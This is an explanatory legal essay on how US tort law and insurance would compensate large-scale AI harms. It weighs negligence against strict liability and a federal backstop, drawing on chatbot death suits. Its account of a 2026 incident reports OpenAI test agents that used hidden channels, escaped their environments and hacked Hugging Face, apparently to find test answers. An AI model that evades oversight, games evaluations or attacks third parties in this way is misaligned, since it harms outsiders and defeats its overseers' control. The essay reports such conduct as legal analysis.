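# Compensating large-scale AI damage through US tort law, and the case for a federal backstop

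## What large-scale AI damage is and how US tort law compensates

Large-scale AI damage is billions of dollars of harm caused by an AI system or by someone using one. It can include deaths, injuries, ruined property and lost income. Congress has not set up a fund or insurance scheme for victims in the United States, so they would have to sue, most of them in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay damages.

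How much the victims recovered would depend on whether a court recognised their kind of loss and whether the company they sued, together with its insurers, could pay. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a 65-page primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, was an early full treatment of the question. It explains the basic features of tort law for readers without legal training and examines what those features mean for developers, the companies that train and release AI models. (A deployer is a business that uses a developer's model in its own product or work.) In the much longer *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, argues that tort law matters so much for AI because it applies to a new technology automatically, before any legislature has acted, and because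 there is still little advance regulation of AI development.

### What a claimant has to prove

A tort claim is a civil lawsuit in which an injured person, the claimant, sues the person or company she blames. She has to show that her account is more likely true than not, a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial. Most claims end in a settlement, for an amount based on what each side expects a court to do.

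The commonest tort is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It has four elements. Take a patient who dies because an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision, has shut down a hospital's scheduling system and surgery comes too late. Her family would have to establish:

- Duty: the developer owed people like her a duty of care. Courts readily find one where a company's conduct creates a risk of physical injury.
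- Breach: the developer did less than a reasonable company would have done, for example by skipping a test or ignoring an alarm.
- Causation: she would have lived if the developer had taken care, and her death was a foreseeable kind of result of the carelessness.
- Damage: she suffered an actual loss. A near miss, however reckless, gives nobody a claim for damages.

A family that fails to prove any one of the four recovers nothing. If the hospital was also careless, perhaps because it kept no backup, the court may assign it a share of the blame and the damages.

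Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. The claimant must still prove causation and damage, but not breach. *How Should AI Liability Work?*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the example of a neighbour's dog that slips through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour pays, however good the fence was. American courts apply strict liability in only a few situations, and the standard example is blasting with explosives.

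Products liability, which holds manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products, falls between negligence and strict liability. A product can be defective because one unit was made incorrectly, because the whole design is unsafe, or because the manufacturer left out a warning. Liability for manufacturing errors is strict. For unsafe designs, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the injury, a test that closely resembles negligence. It is uncertain how far these rules apply to AI. Ramakrishnan counts a developer's internal use of its own model among the situations that products liability may not cover, since the developer has sold nothing.

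Nearly all of this is state law. Judges in each state built it case by case (such law is called common law), state legislatures amend it, and federal courts mostly apply it unchanged. An accident that causes harm in several states can therefore fall under different rules in each. California, for instance, passed a statute in 2025, AB 316, that bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the common law influence courts, has begun a project on AI liability. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University as the project's reporters, who do the drafting.

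A claimant who wins gets compensatory damages, which are meant to put her back where she was before the harm. They cover medical bills, lost earnings, repairs, and pain. If the defendant's conduct was much worse than careless, a court may add punitive damages beyond the victim's loss to punish and deter such conduct.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI, an internal research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible; the agents communicated over unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and entered other companies' systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which recovered about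 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents seem to have guessed that Hugging Face stored the solutions to their test and searched for them there, which was easier than doing the exercise. According to a complaint described in Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026), about 1,200 agents used a hidden communication channel and about 700 joined the attack.

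Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and their target had no part in the test. The case is useful for tort law because a stranger to the developer has no contract to sue under.

A claimant would have considerable evidence of breach. OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI could contest causation, because the agents got in through two flaws in Hugging Face's own software for processing datasets. The law also does not yet settle whether such agents are an extension of the company, as Fortune noted in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), though California's AB 316 rules out the most direct version of the argument that they are not.

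Damage is the weak element of a tort claim here. IBTimes UK reports that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently linked to hacking benchmarks, and that Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models or data. Two dollar figures have circulated, and neither measures a victim's loss. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for computing power worth $100 million, but the public reports include no itemised bill to support the request. *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not agreed by late July. The other figure is a cost to OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. Outside experts told Fortune, for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that the company had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate it.

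Several parties have sued, and the reported suits are after something other than compensation for the people hacked:

- On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI from entering computers without authorisation. It seeks no damages, Constantin reports, and OpenAI calls the case meritless.
- In November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks, as its title indicates, for court orders.
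- On 16 November the state of California sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

California's suit comes closest to tort, because one of its two claims is public nuisance, an old tort that covers conduct harming a whole community. But even a complete victory would do little for Hugging Face. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, plus any profits OpenAI made from the conduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Civil penalties punish the defendant without compensating the victim, and an order to give up profits is based on what OpenAI gained, not on what others lost. No court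 has ruled yet, and OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

As of December 2026, there is no public report of a damages claim by Hugging Face or its users. Delangue said that his company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* (2026), a Romanian article that draws on Politico. If the report is accurate, later claimants may face the same obstacle. American claimants normally pay their own lawyers even when they win, so a modest loss may never reach court.

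### Where the money comes from

A judgment compensates the victim only if someone has the money to pay it. Companies buy liability insurance to cover judgments, and the insurer usually runs the defence as well.

Suppose a court orders a company to pay $100 million. Under its main insurance policy, the company pays the first $5 million itself and the insurer pays the next $20 million. An excess policy, which begins where the main one stops, pays another $50 million. The company must pay the remaining $25 million from its own assets. Insurers also buy insurance of their own, from reinsurers. A reinsurer owes money to the insurer and normally owes nothing directly to the victims, but the amount of risk reinsurers will accept limits how large a policy anyone can buy.

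If the company cannot find the last $25 million, it will probably file for bankruptcy, which halts most lawsuits and collection efforts against it. Lenders who hold collateral are paid first from its value. Tort victims usually rank with the unsecured creditors, who share whatever is left in proportion to what the company owes them. If $15 million is left after the costs of the bankruptcy, and the company owes $25 million to the victims and another $25 million to other unsecured creditors, each unsecured creditor gets 30 cents on the dollar and the victims collect $7.5 million. Shareholders lose their investment but ordinarily owe nothing more. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when its assets and insurance fall short of the damages.

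Payment can fail earlier in the sequence because an insurer pays only for what its policy covers. An exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy, can eliminate a whole layer of coverage. Victims may also have their own insurance. A warehouse's property insurer pays for the spoiled stock and then seeks to recover the money from the developer in the warehouse's place, so part of a large AI lawsuit could well be insurers suing other insurers' customers.

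### Kinds of large loss

How a claim will fare depends on more than the size of the loss. One kind of large AI loss is mass injury or property damage from a single event. For example, an AI agent might disable safety controls at a chemical plant, causing deaths and building fires. Courts have long handled tort claims from such disasters. Each victim has a serious injury and a reason to sue, and all can point to the same cause.

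Business losses can instead spread through shared software. Thousands of firms may depend on one model or a service built with it. When it stops working, their operations stop too, followed by those of their suppliers and customers, often without any property damage or bodily injury. The vendor's contracts with its direct customers commonly cap what it owes them, and firms further down the chain have no contract with the vendor.

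Diffuse harm is spread over so many people, or so many causes, that no single claim is large or easy to prove. An AI adviser that makes slightly worse financial choices for ten million households might cost each of them $200, or $2 billion in total. Few households would find it worth hiring a lawyer, and few could show that the adviser, rather than the market, caused their loss. Class actions, in which one suit covers many people's claims, help with the legal expense but do much less to help prove what caused the loss.

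### An invented accident

A single hypothetical accident makes it easier to compare the proposals for dealing with such losses. Its figures are illustrative round numbers, not a forecast. A widely deployed AI agent disables hospital and logistics software across the United States for a week. Three hundred people die, and each death is counted as a $10 million loss. Property worth $7 billion is damaged or destroyed. People and firms whose own property was untouched, such as shops with no deliveries and drivers with no loads, lose $50 billion of income.

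| Loss in the invented accident | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 300 deaths at $10 million each | $3 billion | 5% |
| Property damage | $7 billion | 12% |
| Income lost by those whose own property was untouched | $50 billion | 83% |
| Total | $60 billion | 100% |

Tort law was designed to compensate losses like the $10 billion for deaths and property, if the claimants can prove the rest of their case. The other $50 billion is pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury to the claimant's own body or property, and courts in most states generally refuse to compensate it. The scenario includes no diffuse harm. It also doesn't specify how careful the developer was, because some of the proposals depend on that and others ignore it.

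### A backstop for whom

A federal backstop would commit the government to pay for harm to others from an accident like this one, above what private insurance and industry funds cover. The money would go to the bereaved families, the owners of ruined property and, if Congress chose to include them, the firms that lost income.

In arguments about AI finance, "backstop" can also mean a federal guarantee of the money that AI companies borrow to build data centres and buy chips. This guarantee pays lenders when a borrower defaults, which can happen because of poor sales, without any accident. If the developer in the hypothetical accident went bankrupt, a guarantee of its loans would repay its banks in full, but the families of the 300 dead would still be waiting with the unsecured creditors to be paid.

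## The case for relying on negligence law

In his *Yale Journal on Regulation* article, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main liability rule for AI developers, with some changes that judges could make case by case. Most legal scholars who write about AI liability want to replace negligence with something stricter. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to developers today, because the states have not settled whether software counts as a product.

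He judges liability rules mostly by how well they prevent harm and how much useful activity they allow. He largely sets aside what a company owes its victim as a matter of justice. A rule can therefore do well on his test and still leave accident victims without compensation.

### Reach and benefits

His first reason is that negligence applies to almost anything a developer does that could physically injure someone. Products liability mostly depends on a sale, so it has gaps beyond internal use. It may also not cover people hurt because a developer let thieves copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), posted the weights online for free, or gave a dangerous but perfectly functional model to a customer it had reason to distrust. A products claim over the Hugging Face attack could fail because OpenAI was only testing its model, which would not be an obstacle to a negligence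 claim.

Ramakrishnan's second reason is that courts deciding whether a company was careless can count benefits that the company does not collect. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, omitting a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the resulting loss. Juries usually hear only the phrase "reasonable care", but the formula makes his point easier to see.

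Suppose that one more safety test would cost the developer $20 million and cut the chance of the hypothetical accident by half a percentage point. Counting only the accident's $10 billion in deaths and property damage, the test would prevent $50 million of expected loss. Suppose also that the delay would cost hospitals and other users $40 million in benefits that the developer could not have charged for. The full cost of the test would then be $60 million, so under negligence law a court could find it reasonable to release the model without it. A strictly liable developer would run the test because its own $20 million cost is less than the $50 million expected loss, even though society as a whole would be $10 million worse off.

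Ramakrishnan expects this distortion to be worst in small decisions about what a model will answer. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine, it would make the model refuse such questions far too often. The economist Steven Shavell and the law professor Gabriel Weil would address this by keeping strict liability and having the government subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how the developer treats a particular question, since the company would get the money whether or not the model answered. Officials would have to value an enormous range of uses to design a subsidy precise enough to do so.

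He is convincing about medicine doses, where the benefits are familiar and users lose something every day to refusals. His argument is weaker for precautions against a catastrophe, because nobody can measure the probability of one with confidence. If the test in the example cut the risk by a full percentage point, it would prevent $100 million of expected loss, and skipping it would be careless after all. If the developer was right to skip the test but the accident happened anyway, the families of the 300 dead would recover nothing from it.

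### Duty, and the criminal who misuses the model

If an AI agent shuts down hospital software by itself, the patients should have little trouble establishing that the developer owed them a duty of care, even though they never dealt with it, because its own system created the danger. Duty is harder to establish when a person does the harm and the claimant says that the developer should have stopped him. American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a famous exception, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens.

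OpenAI is now fighting an attempt to extend that exception to chatbots. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a school. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) describes the 41 resulting suits in a California federal court. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. The claimants say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case fell below its threshold for notifying the police, and that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

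Even where there is a duty, the defendant may argue that the criminal's choice broke the chain of causation. Courts usually accept this argument if the crime was unforeseeable, but usually reject it if the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock, for example, cannot escape liability by blaming the intruder. By the same reasoning, a developer would struggle to blame the hackers who used its model if it released the model knowing that it could break into hospital networks and that its safeguards were weak.

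Ramakrishnan does not think developers should be liable for every misuse of their models. If a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, he thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable merely because the teaching helped. Judges often dismiss comparable claims early by ruling that the defendant owed no duty. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers hold a driving licence. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, that liability should attach only to specific applications and never to the underlying model. But he does not say exactly where liability should begin, and a criminal attack on hospitals using a commercial model could be a borderline case.

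Three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University may help show where that boundary lies. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 2026). It also argues that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The claimants have since amended their complaints, and Mathur-Ashton reported a new motion to dismiss on 25 November (*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

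The Tumbler Ridge claimants probably have a better argument on foreseeability than a widow suing in Florida, because OpenAI's staff had looked at the user in the Tumbler Ridge case. The widow's complaint says that ChatGPT should have recognised the threat from the conversations and "failed to connect the dots", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. After a large cyberattack, the developer might never have heard of the attacker, but its pre-release tests could still show that it knew what an attacker might do with the model.

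### Proving that the developer was careless

To prove breach, a claimant's lawyers normally begin with discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents. They look for the developer's tests, the results, and the reasons for releasing the model anyway. Expert witnesses then explain what a reasonable company would have done. If the claimant has too little evidence, the judge can end the case before a jury hears it.

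Ramakrishnan would make this step easier when a model behaves outrageously. Under his proposed malfunction doctrine, the behaviour would itself be enough evidence of breach to get the claimant to a jury. He offers several ways to define a malfunction:

- the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it;
- it violated society's clear expectations about safety;
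- it did something that the developer specifically intended it not to do, or should have intended it not to do.

A chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself would qualify, whereas one that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis to a doctor probably would not. The agent in the invented accident would seem to meet all three definitions if nobody told it to disable the hospitals' software.

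Courts already reason this way in some negligence cases. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, without learning exactly what went wrong. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", and many states have a similar rule for products that malfunction. The milder version of Ramakrishnan's proposal would allow but not require the jury to draw this inference, while the stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care.

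No court has to adopt either version, and Ramakrishnan thinks most victims of egregious behaviour could find enough evidence without them. He worries more about the expense. A claimant who faces years of discovery and an uncertain result will accept a smaller settlement, or may not sue at all.

### Proving that the carelessness caused the harm

A claimant who proves that an AI system killed her husband must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused his death. If the developer skipped a test, for example, she must show that the test would have found the flaw and that the developer would then have fixed it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so courts have developed ways to make this easier to prove.

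Many states apply a heeding presumption when a manufacturer fails to give a warning. The court presumes that the user would have followed a proper warning, and the manufacturer has to produce evidence that the user would have ignored it. If a developer failed to warn hospitals that its agent sometimes deleted system files, claimants could rely on a presumption that the hospitals would have restricted the agent's access. California's courts have generally not adopted this presumption, which disadvantages claimants in the state where much of the AI litigation is taking place.

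*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) is useful for a wider range of mistakes. A naval hospital told Patricia Zuchowicz to take 1,600 milligrams of the drug Danocrine a day, twice the maximum recommended dose. She developed a rare and fatal lung disease. Her husband's experts could link the illness to the drug, but it was harder to show that she would have stayed well on a normal dose. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the judgment in his favour. The court reasoned that doctors avoid overdoses because overdoses raise the risk of harmful side effects, so when such an effect follows an overdose, a judge or jury may infer that the overdose caused it. The hospital then has to offer evidence to the contrary.

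A developer that skipped a test may argue that the model would have failed anyway, just as the hospital could argue that the drug might have harmed the patient at any dose. But if companies run the test to catch agents that disable other people's systems, and the agent did that, *Zuchowicz* supports an inference that skipping the test caused the harm. The inference is weaker if tests of that type often miss such flaws. The court was applying Connecticut law, so judges in other states can take a stricter view.

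### What the chatbot cases have decided

Most rulings on chatbots so far have come at an early stage of litigation, when the judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they would make a valid claim.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* went furthest in addressing the legal questions. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent long periods talking to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Conway was also willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

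The case ended without a trial, so no jury decided whether Character Technologies had been careless. The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026) reported in January that the companies were finalising settlements in five cases, and that Conway had dismissed Garcia's. The parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Conway's ruling doesn't bind other judges, though they may follow it.

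*Raine v. OpenAI* has produced less law. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and blames his "misuse" of the product. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it.

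In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate *Raine* with 11 other suits and stayed all 12 until a trial judge was in place, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33, the local news site The San Francisco Focal reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There is no public report of a verdict in any of them.

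Some of these families are already trying something close to Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the lawyers' motion, which covered eight of the suits. Four of those suits rely on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. They cite a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. OpenAI can object that software does not do anything deliberately. Ramakrishnan's version avoids this objection because it depends only on how the behaviour would look if a person had done it.

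Developers also have two defences that could end a case however careless they were. The first is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Garcia*, Conway was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case. Her ruling was narrower than a rejection of the defence, which is how Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described it. OpenAI has also raised the defence over Tumbler Ridge. In a Florida suit over another shooting, a victim's widow has told the court that free speech cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

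The second defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. It fits chatbots less well because a chatbot composes its answers itself. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*, so her ruling did not decide whether the law protects chatbot companies.

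Lawsuits over social media offer some support for Ramakrishnan's preference, because negligence claims succeeded after products liability claims had failed. In 2023 a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products under products liability law. She let negligence claims against them continue, and held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred those claims. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts.

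### From one death to three hundred

These cases suggest that American courts will hear negligence claims when software contributes to a death. They are less informative about how courts would handle hundreds of deaths at once, partly because a chatbot death depends heavily on one person's history and conversations. OpenAI's answer in *Raine*, for example, is mainly about Adam Raine. Deaths from a hospital shutdown would have a common cause, so in this respect they would be more like deaths from a chemical plant explosion than a series of suicides.

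Individual questions would remain, however. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. The two estates sued separately. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his estate's suit as a duplicate of hers, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge wrote that whether the chatbot's design caused her killing was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his suicide. If two deaths in one house can raise different questions of causation, so can 300 deaths in different hospitals. One patient might have died that week anyway, and another might have lived if her hospital had kept paper records.

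There would also be many more suits. Eight killings in Tumbler Ridge led to 41 suits, some of them from survivors, the province and the school district. At that ratio, which is only a crude guide, the 300 deaths in the hypothetical accident would lead to more than 1,500 suits, and many property owners would sue as well. The chatbot rulings concern deaths and do not help the firms that lost $50 billion in income.

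### The black box objection

A negligence trial is about the company's conduct, and people can understand which tests it ran, which warnings it received and which safeguards it left out. Critics of negligence often question how a victim could show what the developer did wrong when a modern AI model is a vast array of numbers that nobody can read. Ramakrishnan agrees that models are largely opaque, but he expects the claimant to find evidence of carelessness in discovery when the model's behaviour was egregious.

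His answer is stronger in one way when thousands of claims depend on a single decision to release a model. The claimants can share the cost of finding documents and hiring experts. Once a developer has lost on breach in one trial, a court may also bar it from contesting that issue against later claimants, under a rule the Supreme Court approved in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979). If the developer wins against one claimant, the result does not bind the others.

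Courts are wary of letting one jury decide negligence for a large group of victims. By 1995, haemophiliacs who had caught HIV from blood products had brought about 300 suits against the manufacturers. Thirteen had gone to trial, and the manufacturers had won 12. In *In re Rhone-Poulenc Rorer*, a federal appeals court refused to let a single jury decide negligence for everyone, partly because one verdict could have ruined the industry. Victims of one AI release could likewise get different answers from different juries about whether the same decision was negligent. The milder form of the malfunction doctrine would not prevent this, since each jury could choose whether to infer carelessness.

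The doctrine is also weaker when the harms are separate. Suppose a careful developer's chatbot behaves outrageously in one out of every 100 million conversations, and people have a billion conversations with it every day. It will behave outrageously about ten times a day, and none of those incidents is good evidence of carelessness. A jury would need to know whether the rate was higher than it should have been. Inferring carelessness is much more reasonable when a single agent disables hospitals nationwide, because ordinary safeguards should stop one fault from spreading that far.

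The black box matters most for causation, because a court cannot learn from the company's emails whether a skipped test would have caught the flaw. But this is easier to investigate for AI than for medicine. An expert may be able to run the missing test on the released version of the model, whereas nobody could give Patricia Zuchowicz the correct dose and see whether she stayed healthy. The result would be useful in every claimant's case, though not conclusive, since models can respond differently from one run to the next. So Ramakrishnan's answer to the objection holds up fairly well for a single catastrophic release, provided the developer has kept the model and its records and a court orders access to them.

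Judges could also dismiss the claims before anyone ran such a test. Ramakrishnan wants them to screen many claims closely, so that fear of litigation does not keep useful capabilities off the market. If all the claims depend on the same release decision, one early ruling could defeat thousands of claimants, whereas an early dismissal in an ordinary case defeats only one.

### Fear of lawsuits and safety research

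Ramakrishnan concedes that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers in their own models or publishing what they find, even though society depends on them to discover those dangers. For this reason he calls tort law, used alone, "in certain respects perverse", and he thinks no change in the liability rules can adequately solve the problem.

Negligence law can discourage companies from investigating the risks of their own models. An internal report that a model sometimes attacks other computers is strong evidence for a claimant because it shows that the company knew of the risk. A company that never investigated may also be negligent, but the claimant then has to show what an investigation would have found. Evidence rules give companies only limited protection. Federal courts do not let a claimant use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but they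 often admit the investigation that led to the repairs. The rule does not cover research done before the accident.

Plaintiffs in recent lawsuits have used a developer's own safety work as evidence against it. The Tumbler Ridge claimants rely on the fact that OpenAI's safety system flagged the shooter's account and that employees reviewed it. A company without such a system would not have had that warning. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack likewise uses what OpenAI allegedly admitted about its own testing. Neither case shows that a developer has cut back its safety research, and OpenAI did publish a technical report on the attack. It is unknown how much research the fear of lawsuits prevents, and it would be hard to measure because companies leave little record of studies they decide not to do.

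Ramakrishnan wants to give government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce the risks of their models before release. California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to disclose their precautions against some kinds of severe misuse, but he considers current oversight weak. He would keep tort law alongside the new regulators because the industry could capture them and employs most of the technical experts.

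Compulsory testing would also help claimants. A developer could no longer reduce its legal exposure by skipping the tests, and the results would already exist if an accident happened.

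## The case for strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, who teaches at Touro University Law Center, would use tort law for most of what Ramakrishnan wants regulators to do. In 2024, Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation of AI arrives. Weil replied the same year in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the basic problem that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost.

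Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by him, summarised his framework as a combination of strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages. Developers would have to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. The punitive damages are for risks too large to insure.

### Accidents that no known precaution would prevent

In a negligence case, the claimant usually has to identify something the developer should have done differently. Weil thinks victims of some AI accidents will have nothing to identify. His July 2026 manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, attributes these accidents to "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". A claimant could still argue that the developer should not have released the model at all. Weil believes negligence law does not cover that decision if the developer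 carried it out carefully.

Economists distinguish between how carefully someone does something and how much of it he does. Suppose a truck driver takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier. He drives carefully, but he passes more pedestrians and is more likely to hit one. Few judges would let a jury find the detour negligent. Under strict liability, he would have to compensate anyone he hit, so he would take the detour only if the scenery was worth the extra risk.

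If the developer in the hypothetical accident had run every test known to experts and the agent had disabled the hospitals anyway, the families of the 300 dead would probably lose under negligence law. Under strict liability, they and the property owners could claim their $10 billion once they had proved that the agent caused the harm, without having to show that it resulted from a careless act by the developer. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish in 2027, Weil gives the difficulty of proving that link as another reason to abandon negligence.

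Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In *Raine*, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. A company that told a jury it had released a model it could not control might face punitive damages.

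Weil is probably right about juries, but his precedents help victims less than they seem to. Few models that millions of people use safely every day would count as too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a British judge, Lord Reid, remarked that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot avoid creating a substantial risk. But the claimant, who was hit by a ball on the road outside her house, lost because such an accident was very unlikely. A rare disaster caused by a useful and well-tested model resembles her case, so Weil has identified a real gap.

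### Abnormally dangerous activities

Weil would fill the gap by extending an existing rule. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. The American Law Institute's most recent summary of the rule sets two conditions for an abnormally dangerous activity:

- it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care;
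- it is not in common usage.

In the institute's older version, which many courts still follow, common usage is only one of six factors. Another is whether the activity's value to the community outweighs its danger.

Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) makes a similar case for applying the rule to AI, based on developers' admissions that they do not know what their technology can do, for good or ill.

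Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would accept the extension. They have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun manufacturer, Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to come from the activity itself, not from someone's improper use. A developer whose customer used its model to attack a hospital could make the same argument. A developer would have much more trouble making it after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI was running the agents itself.

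The common usage condition is also a problem, because dangerous capabilities are spreading. Ramakrishnan cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match his company's latest hacking capabilities within 18 months. Courts could reach different answers depending on whether they described the activity as using AI, which a large part of the population does, or as training the most powerful models, which only a few companies do.

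Legislatures could avoid both difficulties by passing a statute. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a bill for states to adopt. It would declare it abnormally dangerous for a frontier developer to develop, train and release a frontier model, and make the developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. A model built and used only for one well-defined task in a constrained setting would not count as high-capability. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care.

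A statute would still need a defensible boundary. Ramakrishnan compares three capabilities: conducting a whole cyberattack on critical infrastructure, finding flaws in sophisticated code, and finding flaws in simple code. The first is more dangerous than the others, but he sees no natural point at which danger becomes abnormal. He thinks a court would end up asking how much risk the release created and what justified it, as courts already do in negligence cases. The institute's bill partly avoids this problem by classifying developers and models instead of individual skills. Because the bill targets catastrophes, it would also leave most everyday disputes, such as those over medicine doses, to the ordinary rules.

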